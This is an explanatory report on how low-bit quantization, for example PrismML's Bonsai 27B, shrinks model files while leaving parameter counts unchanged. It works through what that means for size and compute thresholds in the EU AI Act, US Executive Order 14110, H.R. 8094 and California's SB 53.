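# Parameter-count and storage thresholds in AI regulation under low-bit quantization

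## How a model's size is measured and what quantization does to it

A large language model is, in practice, a file of numbers produced by training, called parameters or weights. A model's size is usually given as its parameter count, so a "27B" model has roughly 27 billion parameters. Some AI laws and bills use that count to decide which developers have duties. When everyone stored each parameter in 16 bits, the count also determined the file size, so it made little difference which of the two a rule used. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, usually by rounding it to one of a small set of values, which shrinks the file but leaves the count the same.

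Bonsai 27B is an example of quantization taken nearly as far as it can go. The startup PrismML (2026) announced it on July 14, 2026 as a compressed version of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B. The original occupies about 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* gives 5.9 GB for a version in which each weight takes one of three values and 3.9 GB for a version in which each takes one of two. Both versions keep most of the original's test scores. A rule could therefore base its threshold on the parameter count (27 billion), the original's storage size (54 GB) or the compressed size (as low as 3.9 GB).

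### From parameters to bytes

Bit-width is the nominal number of bits that store one parameter. A model's footprint is the number of bytes its weights take up on disk or in memory. Since a byte holds eight bits,

footprint in bytes ≈ number of parameters × effective bits per weight ÷ 8

where "effective" bits are an average over everything the weight file has to hold, for reasons that come below. At 16 bits the formula reduces to two bytes per parameter. That gives 54 GB for 27 billion parameters, and about 800 GB for models near 400 billion, the figure that Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *All for 1-Bit*, give for open models of that size.

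Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Those operations have already happened, so the total does not fall when someone downloads the finished weights and rounds them.

### Rounding with a shared scale

The simplest quantization method, described in *Beyond 4 Bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026), divides each weight in a group by a shared scale, rounds the result to the nearest whole number, and stores that number. Multiplying the stored number by the scale gives an approximation of the original weight. With b bits there are 2^b possible whole numbers, so there are 16 at four bits and 4 at two.

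In the symmetric version of the method, the scale is the largest magnitude among the weights divided by 2^(b−1), where b is the number of bits. For the five weights −0.40, 0.23, 0.06, −0.11 and 0.31, the four-bit scale is 0.40 ÷ 8 = 0.05. The weight 0.23 is 4.6 scale units, which rounds to 5 and is converted back to 0.25. At two bits, the scale is 0.20 and the available whole numbers are −2, −1, 0 and 1. The weight 0.31 is 1.55 units, which would round to 2 but is capped at 1, so it is converted back to 0.20.

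| Original | 4 bits (scale 0.05) | 2 bits (scale 0.20) | Ternary (scale 0.31) | 1 bit (scale 0.22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.22 |
| 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.06 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

(The last two columns use the average magnitude of the weights that stay nonzero as the scale. Other choices are possible.)

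The four-bit copy is never off by more than 0.02. The one-bit copy keeps only each weight's sign, so the small weight 0.06 becomes almost four times too large. Ternary weights, which can be −1, 0 or +1 times the scale, avoid that error. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* explains that the zero lets a model switch off a connection, which a binary weight can't do because it is always positive or negative.

### Effective bits per weight

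The scale takes up storage too. In the example above, five four-bit codes need 20 bits and a 16-bit scale needs 16 more, which comes to 7.2 bits per weight and would defeat the purpose. Real formats spread one scale over many more weights. Bonsai uses groups of 128, so each weight carries 16/128 = 0.125 bits of scale, and the one-bit version costs

1 + 16/128 = 1.125 bits per weight.

A ternary value has three possible states, which carry log₂3 ≈ 1.585 bits of information, so the ternary version costs

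log₂3 + 16/128 ≈ 1.71 bits per weight.

PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* lists about 27.3 billion weights for the language part of the model. With that count, the footprint formula gives 3.8 GB and 5.8 GB, close to the announced sizes.

Current software does not reach the ideal ternary figure, because it stores each three-valued weight in two bits and leaves the fourth state unused. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 1.7B gguf*, which covers a smaller model in the same family, describes a layout in which 128 weights take 32 bytes of codes and 2 bytes of scale, or 2.125 bits per weight. The downloadable 27B file is therefore about 7.2 GB. A model's footprint also depends on which of its files is measured. PrismML publishes the same ternary weights in a 7.59 GB file that stores each scale twice, once per 64 weights, to match the layout in other software. For tools that cannot read one-bit weights,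 PrismML's *1-bit Bonsai 27B* offers the one-bit model unpacked into 16-bit numbers, which takes about 54 GB again but adds no information.

Builds labeled "4-bit" or "2-bit" usually store more bits per weight than the label suggests. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) added up the size of every stored block of weights, divided the total by the parameter count, and found that the conventional builds were 11 to 40% above their labels. Ferrara's measurements and PrismML's file sizes for the Qwen3.6-27B family are as follows.

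| Build | Label | Measured bits per weight | Footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16-bit | 16.00 | 54 GB |
| Q4_K_XL | 4-bit | 5.235 | 17.6 GB |
| IQ2_XXS | 2-bit | 2.789 | 9.4 GB |
| Ternary Bonsai | ternary | 2.128 | 7.2 GB |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 1-bit | 1.128 | 3.9 GB |

Scales explain only part of the excess. Most of it arises because quantizer designers try to use higher precision for the parts of the network that tolerate rounding badly. In the "2-bit" build, Ferrara found most of the weights stored at 2.14 bits, the attention layers (which relate words in the text to one another) at 3.55, and the output head, which turns the final result into a choice of next word, at 4.53. Two builds with the same label can also differ. Ferrara measured 2.22 bits in one "2-bit" build of Google's Gemma-4-31B, while PrismML gives 3.0 for another, which makes the second file about a third larger.

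Research papers also use labels that understate how many bits a model stores. Zhao and colleagues compared four methods called binarization and found that they store between 2.51 and 3.50 bits per weight once scales, masks and lists of exceptional weights are counted. Their own method does store 1.0 bit per weight, but that figure covers only the linear-layer weights it targets, not the whole file. A storage rule based on "4-bit" or "1-bit" models would therefore rely on a marketing term. Measured bytes are easy to obtain and would leave little to dispute, at least once the rule specifies which file to measure.

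### Compressing a finished model or training for low precision

Post-training quantization compresses a finished model with little or no further training, and anyone who has the weights can do it. A typical method runs a few hundred text samples through the model, then picks rounded values that keep each layer's output close to the original. GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. Sukthanker and colleagues estimate that compressing Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model of 3.84 billion parameters, to two bits uses only about 1 GB of memory on a single GPU. At such low bit widths, they prefer to code several weights together as one entry in a learned list, because rounding each weight separately after training works badly. The effective bits then include the index into the list and a share of the list itself.

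In quantization-aware training, the network computes with rounded weights, and training adjusts the underlying high-precision weights according to the error in the final output, so that they work once rounded. Rounding has no useful slope for that adjustment to follow, so training usually computes the adjustment as if the rounding had not happened. This method needs far more memory. Sukthanker and colleagues estimate about 14 bytes per parameter, or 53.8 GB for Phi-4-mini. A model with 30.5 billion parameters needs 427 GB instead of 7.6 GB, or six high-end H100 GPUs instead of one.

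Developers introduce low precision at different stages. BitNet, a Microsoft design, trains with low-bit weights from the start, an approach that *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B* (2026) contrasts with converting a model after training. PrismML started from Alibaba's finished weights. Other companies introduce low precision near the end of their own development. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI ran the later training stages of its two open models with most of the weights already at 4.25 bits. Lockwood's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* records that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used quantization-aware training to store most of its V4-Pro model in four bits. OpenAI and DeepSeek released these models already compressed, so nobody downstream had to shrink them.

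### Pruning and distillation

Quantization normally doesn't change a model's parameter count, unlike other ways to make a model smaller. For example, NVIDIA (2026) lists 27 billion parameters for its four-bit build of Qwen3.6-27B, the same as for the original.

Pruning removes weights that contribute little. If a developer cuts out whole rows or layers, the network has fewer parameters by any count. If the developer only sets individual weights to zero, the parameter count depends on whether zeros are included. STBLLM, one of the four methods in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, keeps four of every eight weights. It still needs 3.5 bits per weight, more than the other three methods, partly because the file has to record which weights were kept.

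Distillation trains a new, usually smaller, model with its own weights on the outputs of a larger one. The term is also used when the parameter count does not change, so describing a model as "distilled" does not establish how many parameters it has. Sukthanker and colleagues, for example, use the full-precision model as a teacher for its own two-bit copy, to recover accuracy lost in rounding.

In an extreme form of quantization, the method of Zhao and colleagues replaces each weight matrix with the product of two matrices that contain only plus and minus ones. At a budget of one bit per original weight, the two matrices together hold about as many entries as the original, and at half a bit they would hold about half as many. It isn't obvious whether a regulator should count the stored entries or the original weights they represent.

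### Total and active parameters

Alibaba Cloud calls Qwen3.6-27B a dense model, meaning that every parameter is used to process every token (a word or fragment of a word). Many of the largest open models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which much of each layer consists of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open model, each layer has 128 experts and the router picks four, so only 5.13 billion of the model's 116.83 billion parameters are "active" for each token.

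The active parameter count determines how much arithmetic each token requires. Training compute also depends on it, and a common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per training token. DeepSeek says V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and Lockwood says it was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The rule therefore puts its training compute at a little under 10^25 FLOP.

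The model's footprint depends on its total parameter count, because any expert may be needed for the next token. OpenAI lists the gpt-oss-120b file at 60.8 GiB. A gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte, so the file is 65.3 GB, or 4.47 bits for each of the 116.83 billion parameters. The average is above 4.25 bits because the parts outside the experts keep higher precision.

Both counts depend on conventions. OpenAI leaves the input embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, out of its active figure; including them would raise it from 5.1 to about 5.7 billion. DeepSeek (2026) gives two active figures for its V4.1-Flash model, 8 billion for input and 16 billion for output, because reading a prompt uses only half of the layers. DeepSeek's headline total for the model is 552 billion, but vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running it, itemizes the 511 GB file and lists two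 components that the headline omits: lookup tables with 196.6 billion parameters and a helper network of roughly 14 billion that drafts text ahead of the main model. Including them raises the total to about 763 billion, 38% more. The scales take another 21.9 GiB. If a regulation set a parameter threshold between 552 and 763 billion, whether the model exceeded it would depend on which parameters were counted, and so far the developer decides that.

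### Running memory

A computer needs more memory to run a model than to store it. According to LM Studio's *Bonsai 27B*, memory must hold not only the weights but also intermediate results, working buffers, an optional component for reading images, and the KV cache, which stores results for the text so far so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text. PrismML found that the ternary model, whose weights take up 7.15 GB, used 8.4 GB of memory with a context of about 4,000 tokens and 14.7 GB with 100,000. Neurohive reports that the cache alone reaches 17.2 GB in 16-bit form at the full window of 262,000 tokens. Compressing the cache to four bits cuts that to about a quarter.

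This affects claims about which devices can run a model. A single app on a 12 GB iPhone can use about 6 GB of memory, so the ternary file does not fit. The one-bit weights fit, and after about 1.3 GB of overhead, some memory is left for a conversation. LM Studio's stated minimum of 4 GB of RAM leaves almost none. At 100,000 tokens without cache compression, the one-bit model needs at least 11.6 GB, nearly three times the size of its weights.

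## Which rules count parameters, and which look at file size or storage

AI rules that refer to a model's size measure it in parameters, and no enacted law appears to depend on how many bytes the weights occupy. The parameter count rarely determines who has legal duties. The EU AI Act treats it as evidence about a model and requires developers to report it. A bill in the US Congress uses it loosely as part of a definition. A US executive order, the only text covered here that made a minimum count a strict condition, is no longer in force.

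| Text | Wording on parameters | Role of the count | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recital 98 | "at least a billion" | Evidence that a model is general-purpose | Not binding by itself |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | "number of parameters", no figure | One of seven criteria for designating systemic risk | In force |
| EU AI Act, Annexes XI and XII | "number of parameters", no figure | Information that providers must document | In force |
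| EU Model Documentation Form | Exact count and eight size bands | A way to report the count | Part of a voluntary code |
| US Executive Order 14110 | "at least tens of billions" | Strict condition in the general definition, but not for reporting duties | Revoked January 2025 |
| US H.R. 8094 | "generally contains at least 1,000,000,000" | Usual feature of a foundation model; further tests decide who is covered | Bill introduced March 2026 |
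| California SB 53 | None | None; the law counts training operations and revenue | Enacted September 2025 |

### The one-billion figure in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places some duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Under the Act's binding definition, a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into a variety of other products. The definition, which the European Commission quotes in its guidance, contains no number.

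The EU AI Act's one-billion-parameter figure appears in recital 98. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 98 Model determination based on parameters*, "models with at least a billion of parameters" trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale" "should be considered" general and competent across a wide range of tasks. Self-supervision means that the model learns by predicting parts of the data, without human labels.

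The recital gives a reason to treat a model above the one-billion-parameter line as general-purpose, but no reason to treat a model below it as anything else. The drafters wrote only that the number of parameters "could" help determine generality, "inter alia" (among other things). A developer with a 900-million-parameter model therefore couldn't rely on the recital to stay outside the Act. In practice, the European Commission now looks at training compute first. Its July 2025 guidelines use 10^23 FLOP, which its *General FAQ* describes as typical for training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset.

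One billion parameters is also a low threshold by current standards. PrismML's Ternary Bonsai 1.7B exceeds it, although the model takes up only about 0.45 GB at 2.125 bits per weight.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office began enforcing these duties on August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

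### Parameters as evidence of systemic risk

The Act adds heavier duties for providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. According to Lenhart, Adams and colleagues' guide to AI definitions from Aspen Digital, they must notify the authorities, evaluate the model, reduce the risks they identify, report serious incidents and protect the model with appropriate security.

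Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. When it does so, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, the first of which is the number of parameters.

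Parameter count is listed first but carries no special weight. The other criteria are the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, reach in the EU market and the number of users. For market reach, 10,000 registered business users are enough to presume a high impact. The annex sets no figure for parameters, so developers have no threshold to stay below. The Commission could cite a very large count as one reason to designate a model, or designate a small model because of its benchmark results.

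The criterion might matter for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose estimated training compute is a little under 10^25 FLOP and so would not trigger the presumption. The Commission could still cite the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, its test results and its number of users as grounds for designating it. Rounding the weights to fewer bits would not in itself remove any of those grounds, though it might lower the test results.

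### What developers have to report

Elsewhere, the AI Act treats the parameter count only as information to document. Annex XI covers the technical documentation that a provider keeps for the authorities, and Annex XII covers what it gives to downstream companies that build the model into their own products. Both require "the architecture and number of parameters", whatever the number is. Neither lists the bit-width or the size of the weight file.

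Annex XI also says that providers must supply the listed information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile" of the model, which suggests that a small developer with a small model can write less. The Act doesn't define "size" here. It most naturally means parameter count, since the same annex requires the parameter count a few lines later, but a provider of a heavily compressed model could try to argue that it means bytes. Winning that argument would only reduce the amount of documentation required.

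The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* turns these annexes into boxes to fill in. It belongs to the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can sign to show that they comply. (A provider who doesn't sign can show compliance by other adequate means.) The form has a field for the total number of parameters, to at least two significant figures. That field is for the AI Office, which sees it only on request. National authorities and downstream companies get one of eight bands instead:

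- 1 to 500 million
- 500 million to 5 billion
- 5 to 15 billion
- 15 to 50 billion
- 50 to 100 billion
- 100 to 500 billion
- 500 billion to 1 trillion
- more than 1 trillion

Here is where some current models would fall.

| Model | Total parameters | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 3.84 billion | 500 million to 5 billion |
| Qwen3.6-27B, original or compressed | 27 billion | 15 to 50 billion |
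| gpt-oss-120b | 116.83 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 or about 763 billion | 500 billion to 1 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | more than 1 trillion |

The bands are a poor guide to storage size. The one-bit Bonsai version of Qwen3.6-27B takes 3.9 GB but sits two bands above Phi-4-mini, which takes about 7.7 GB at 16 bits. Moving to a different band changes which box a provider ticks on the form, but not its legal duties.

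The form asks for the *total* number of parameters, so providers of mixture-of-experts models cannot report only the active ones. DeepSeek would have to enter 1.6 trillion for V4-Pro, not 49 billion. The form asks providers to describe how they measured or estimated training compute and energy, but not how they counted parameters. DeepSeek could therefore report V4.1-Flash as 5.5 × 10^11 or 7.6 × 10^11, depending on whether it includes the lookup tables and the drafting network. Only the AI Office would see the difference, because both figures fall in the same band.

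A few other fields are relevant to compressed models but don't record their size. Providers list the publicly available versions that the document covers and, for downstream companies, the hardware needed to run the model. They can also supply a secure hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file is altered. A quantized copy would have its own hash, which identifies the file but can't be used to work out its size. If a model was made by modifying another general-purpose model, the provider names the original.

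Many models that people quantize fall outside these documentation duties. Lenhart and colleagues note that the Act sets lighter reporting requirements for open-source general-purpose models than for proprietary ones, unless they pose a systemic risk, in which case it treats both alike.

The EU has since amended the Act without changing these provisions. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postpones the rules for high-risk systems, bans two more practices and gives the AI Office stronger powers (Council of the EU, 2026). Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act still includes the number of parameters in Annexes XI, XII and XIII. The Commission can update all three annexes by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, so it could add a field for effective bits per weight without another full round of lawmaking.

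### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, included a minimum parameter count in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The next administration revoked the order on January 20, 2025. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reproduces the definition. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision, contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. Examples included helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and finding software flaws to exploit.

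A model had to meet all of these conditions, so a low parameter count was enough to exclude it. An eight-billion-parameter model that gave real help with a biological weapon would have fallen outside the definition. The threshold was unclear, since "tens of billions" could start at ten billion or at twenty.

The order's reporting duties used a different test. The Commerce Department was to set the technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, whatever its parameter count. Lenhart and colleagues say that the rules Commerce later proposed also relied on 10^26 operations for general models.

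For an ordinary language model, the compute threshold was much harder to reach than the parameter threshold. At six operations per parameter per token, a dense model with 20 billion parameters would reach 10^26 operations only after training on about 830 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion. Any model that met the compute threshold at the time would almost certainly have had tens of billions of parameters, so adding the parameter threshold would have changed little.

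### H.R. 8094

A bill before the US House of Representatives, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), again uses the parameter count, but in a weaker form. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced it on March 26, 2026. According to Jacobs's office, the bill is meant to make developers disclose more about how they build, train and test their models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would write the detailed rules.

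Much of the bill's wording resembles that of the executive order, but its sponsors changed the size condition. Under the bill, a foundation model "generally contains at least 1,000,000,000 parameters", which lowers the order's figure by a factor of ten or more. The count is one of several requirements, along with broad training data, a design meant for general output, and wide applicability. Because of the word "generally", a model with slightly fewer than a billion parameters could arguably still qualify, and a court or the FTC would have to decide how far below a billion a model could fall.

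Being a foundation model would not be enough to create duties. The bill covers a company only if the model it provides also meets at least one of these tests:

- It performs well, or someone could easily modify it to perform well, at tasks that could pose a significant risk to areas such as security, civil rights or public health.
- It has more than 10 million monthly users.
- People download it more than 10 million times a month, if users typically download it once.
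- The company trained it with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and other material modifications.

The bill would not cover a company that offers a 27-billion-parameter model with no unusual capabilities to 50,000 users a month, even though the model is well above the one-billion-parameter threshold. The bill would cover the company if the same model had 11 million monthly users. The parameter threshold only excludes small models, and most chatbots with that many users would be well above it. The download test could matter more for compressed models that run on phones, since smaller files are easier to distribute widely.

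The bill also exempts any "fully open-source model" but doesn't define the phrase. Many developers publish a model's weights but withhold its training data, and it isn't clear whether such a model would count as fully open. For a model like Qwen3.6-27B, the answer would matter more than any plausible way of counting parameters.

The FTC could raise or lower the figures for users, downloads and training operations without going back to Congress, but the bill gives it no similar power over the one-billion-parameter figure. If that figure became outdated, the FTC could rely on the word "generally" or wait for Congress to amend the law. The provision on updates is loosely drafted, since it also lets the FTC change a figure for "monthly output instances" in the capability test, which contains no such figure.

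The bill includes the parameter count in its definition but not in the information developers would have to disclose, which includes training data, benchmark results and computing power. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to document the count, though no binding provision sets a minimum count.

### Laws that count something else

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, does not use a parameter count. According to Lenhart and colleagues, its definition of a foundation model comes from a widely cited Stanford paper, but the drafters removed the technical details and kept only broad training data, generality of output and adaptability to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modifications. The law also separates large developers from others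 by annual revenue. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and can recommend changes to the legislature.

California had tried a similar approach in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill's final version combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 operations. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China, regardless of model size.

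*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* helps explain why drafters have preferred compute. People can measure and verify both parameter count and training compute, and both tend to rise with capability. The paper considers compute the best proxy, partly because compute tracks performance most closely and is hard to manipulate. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, so they know early whether a law will apply, although the same is true of parameter count.

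Both measures are proxies for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a rule based on either can drift from its purpose. According to the paper, there is still some value in keeping a partly redundant measure as a backup. Parameter count could serve that role, particularly for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, while outsiders can only estimate the training compute unless the developer publishes it.

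### No threshold in bytes

None of these laws and bills sets a threshold in gigabytes, bits per weight or memory, and no AI law anywhere appears to take effect when a weight file reaches a certain size. Executive Order 14110 also required reporting on large computing clusters, but it defined them by networking speed and computing capacity. H.R. 8094 counts downloads of a model, whether the file is 4 GB or 54 GB.

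The absence of a storage threshold matters because quantization reduces a model's file size but not its parameter count. Ten billion parameters, the lowest reading of "tens of billions" in the executive order, take up 20 GB at 16 bits. If the drafters had set the threshold at 20 GB instead, the conventional 4-bit build of Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters but takes up only 17.6 GB, would have fallen below it.

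### Limits on outgoing data

The closest thing to a storage threshold in use is a limit that some AI developers set, for security, on how much data can leave the servers holding their models' weights. Anthropic described such limits in May 2025, when it announced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. It reasoned that because a large model's weights take up a lot of space, slow outbound traffic would force a thief to spend a long time copying them, giving security staff a better chance to notice and stop the theft.

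Limits on outgoing data are set in bytes rather than parameters, so compressing a model weakens them. They are not legal thresholds, because no one gains or loses a legal duty when a file passes a certain size. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect those models adequately, but it sets no limit on outgoing data. A developer that relies on such a limit can adjust it as files get smaller, without a change in the law.

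## The view that parameter thresholds survive because the count does not change

Rounding the weights of Qwen3.6-27B shrinks it from 54 GB to 3.9 GB but leaves it with 27 billion parameters, so a rule that counts parameters applies equally to both files. A defender of such rules can add that rounding doesn't undo the training that gave the model its abilities. The law can also treat a compressed file as a version of the original model and keep the same company responsible for it. If all of this is right, low-bit quantization gives lawmakers no reason to rewrite a parameter threshold.

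The best support for this view is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's publication page lists only the July 18, 2025 version.

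### What rounding leaves in place

The parameter count stays the same for nearly every quantized model in use, provided that people count weights rather than bytes. PrismML's ternary layout packs four weights into each byte, so a tool that counted bytes without unpacking them would find a quarter of the real number. The factorizing method of Zhao and colleagues is a harder case because it can store fewer entries than the original model had. A legislature could settle both cases by defining the count as the number of parameters before compression.

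Training compute is even harder to reduce after the fact. For the 10^25 FLOP test of systemic risk, the European Commission tells developers who start from existing weights to include the compute that produced those weights. A developer who retrains a full-precision model to work with two-bit weights must therefore count all of the original compute plus the compute used in retraining. Training at low precision from the start doesn't lower the count either, since the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* shows that Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047 closed a similar gap by counting "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not have stayed under the threshold by training with integer arithmetic.

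The Commission is much more lenient about distillation. A company that trains a new, smaller model on a larger one's outputs counts the compute for its own training run, plus the compute used to generate the outputs if they aren't publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the larger model. So the argument that a compute threshold survives because past training cannot be undone holds for quantization but not for distillation, although both can produce a small file from a large model.

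### The same-model rule

The Commission concedes in paragraph 23 of the guidelines that techniques "such as distillation, quantisation, or merging of model weights" make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore defines a model broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities from a large amount of data. The lifecycle includes everything that the same developer, or someone acting on the developer's behalf, does to the model afterwards, whether before or after release.

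Under this rule, a developer that publishes a four-bit copy of its own model has published only one model. It does not need a second set of documentation, but it must keep the existing set up to date and apply its copyright policy throughout the model's lifecycle. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout. Withdrawing the full-precision files and offering only compressed ones would not start a new lifecycle.

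The European Commission "for now" treats every version from one pre-training run by one developer as the same model, and it gives its reasons in a separate FAQ. Developers often make small changes after release and also sell heavily retrained versions under new names, and the Commission doesn't yet see a good way to tell which changes matter. It chose this rule for legal certainty and could revise it.

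The rule sometimes favors developers. The Commission accepts that the grace period for models released before August 2, 2025 may cover a version released after that date. If a developer released a model in early 2025 and adds a two-bit version in December 2026, the new version could be exempt from the duties until August 2027.

### The one-third rule for downstream modifiers

Many quantized models are made by people or companies other than the original developer, whom the Commission calls downstream modifiers. The same-model rule does not cover these models. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

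The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. People who modify large models would therefore reach a fixed threshold sooner than people who make the same change to small ones.

Ordinary quantization takes far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Suppose a developer trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, the token count the Commission gives for two much smaller example models. At six operations per parameter per token, training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is 1.9 × 10^24. The table compares some ways of compressing the model. The first row assumes two operations per parameter per token, because the model processes the samples without being trained on them.

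| What the modifier does | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses rounded values using 1 million tokens of sample text | 5 × 10^16 | about 0.000001% |
| Retrains for low precision on 10 billion tokens | 1.6 × 10^21 | 0.03% |
| Retrains for low precision on 100 billion tokens | 1.6 × 10^22 | 0.3% |
| Retrains for low precision on 12 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10^24 | 33% |

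Post-training quantization uses less than one 30-millionth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. The corrections in a method like GPTQ add some arithmetic, but far too little to reach it. Quantization-aware training uses far more compute but still falls well short, unless the modifier repeats about a third of the original training.

An exception could catch a long retraining run. If a developer has not disclosed how much compute it used and a modifier cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk. For the ordinary 27-billion-parameter model above, the threshold would drop from 12 trillion tokens of retraining to about 206 billion. Rounding a finished model would remain far below it. But two companies that did identical retraining could have different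 legal duties only because one started from a model whose developer had published its token count.

The one-third figure is also only an indication, so a modification that uses less compute could still count as significant. The European Commission obscures this in its General FAQ, which says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Critics object to relying on compute at all. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* points out that downstream companies may find compute hard to measure, and that some low-compute modifications have a large effect on a model and its risks.

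That objection applies less to careful quantization than to fine-tuning, because quantization is normally meant to preserve the model's behavior. The Commission supports its approach with the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a product may count as new after changes "aiming to modify its original performance, purpose or type". A four-bit copy that performs like the original doesn't fit that description. A careless one-bit copy might, because it could lose most of the model's abilities for almost no compute, and the Commission does not specify whether a significant change in capabilities includes a loss.

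### Who is responsible for an outsider's copy

A modifier that stays below the threshold and makes no significant change does not become a provider. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who then has to document the copy. In Orrick's reading, responsibility implicitly stays with the original developer, even though that developer had no part in the modification.

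The guidelines partly support that reading for models with systemic risk. The Commission places duties on those who make large modifications partly because, it argues, the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such modifications will change the risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Quantization is highly foreseeable because people routinely compress popular open models soon after release. A developer that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk would be wise to include low-bit copies in its risk assessment.

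In practice, the original developer may know nothing about the copy. Orrick points out that modifiers have no duty under the Act to tell the developer what they did. The firm recommends contracts that require reporting and allow audits, but such terms sit badly with open models. The Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk from most documentation duties only if anyone may freely access, use, modify and redistribute them, and a developer that adds restrictions could lose the exemption. (The exemption never covers the copyright policy or the public summary of training content.)

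Orrick also says a company might become a modified model's provider, however much compute it used, if it puts the model on the market under its own name or trademark. PrismML sells its compressed Qwen model as "Bonsai", so this possible exception could matter a good deal for quantized models. It is also unclear whether a modifier must add up a series of small modifications, so Orrick advises companies to track them.

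A modifier that becomes a provider has narrower duties than the original developer. It has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full set of risk duties and has to notify the Commission.

### Parameter count as a backup measure

A weaker version of the view is that compute is the better measure, but the parameter count should stay as a second check. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* sees some value in that backup role.

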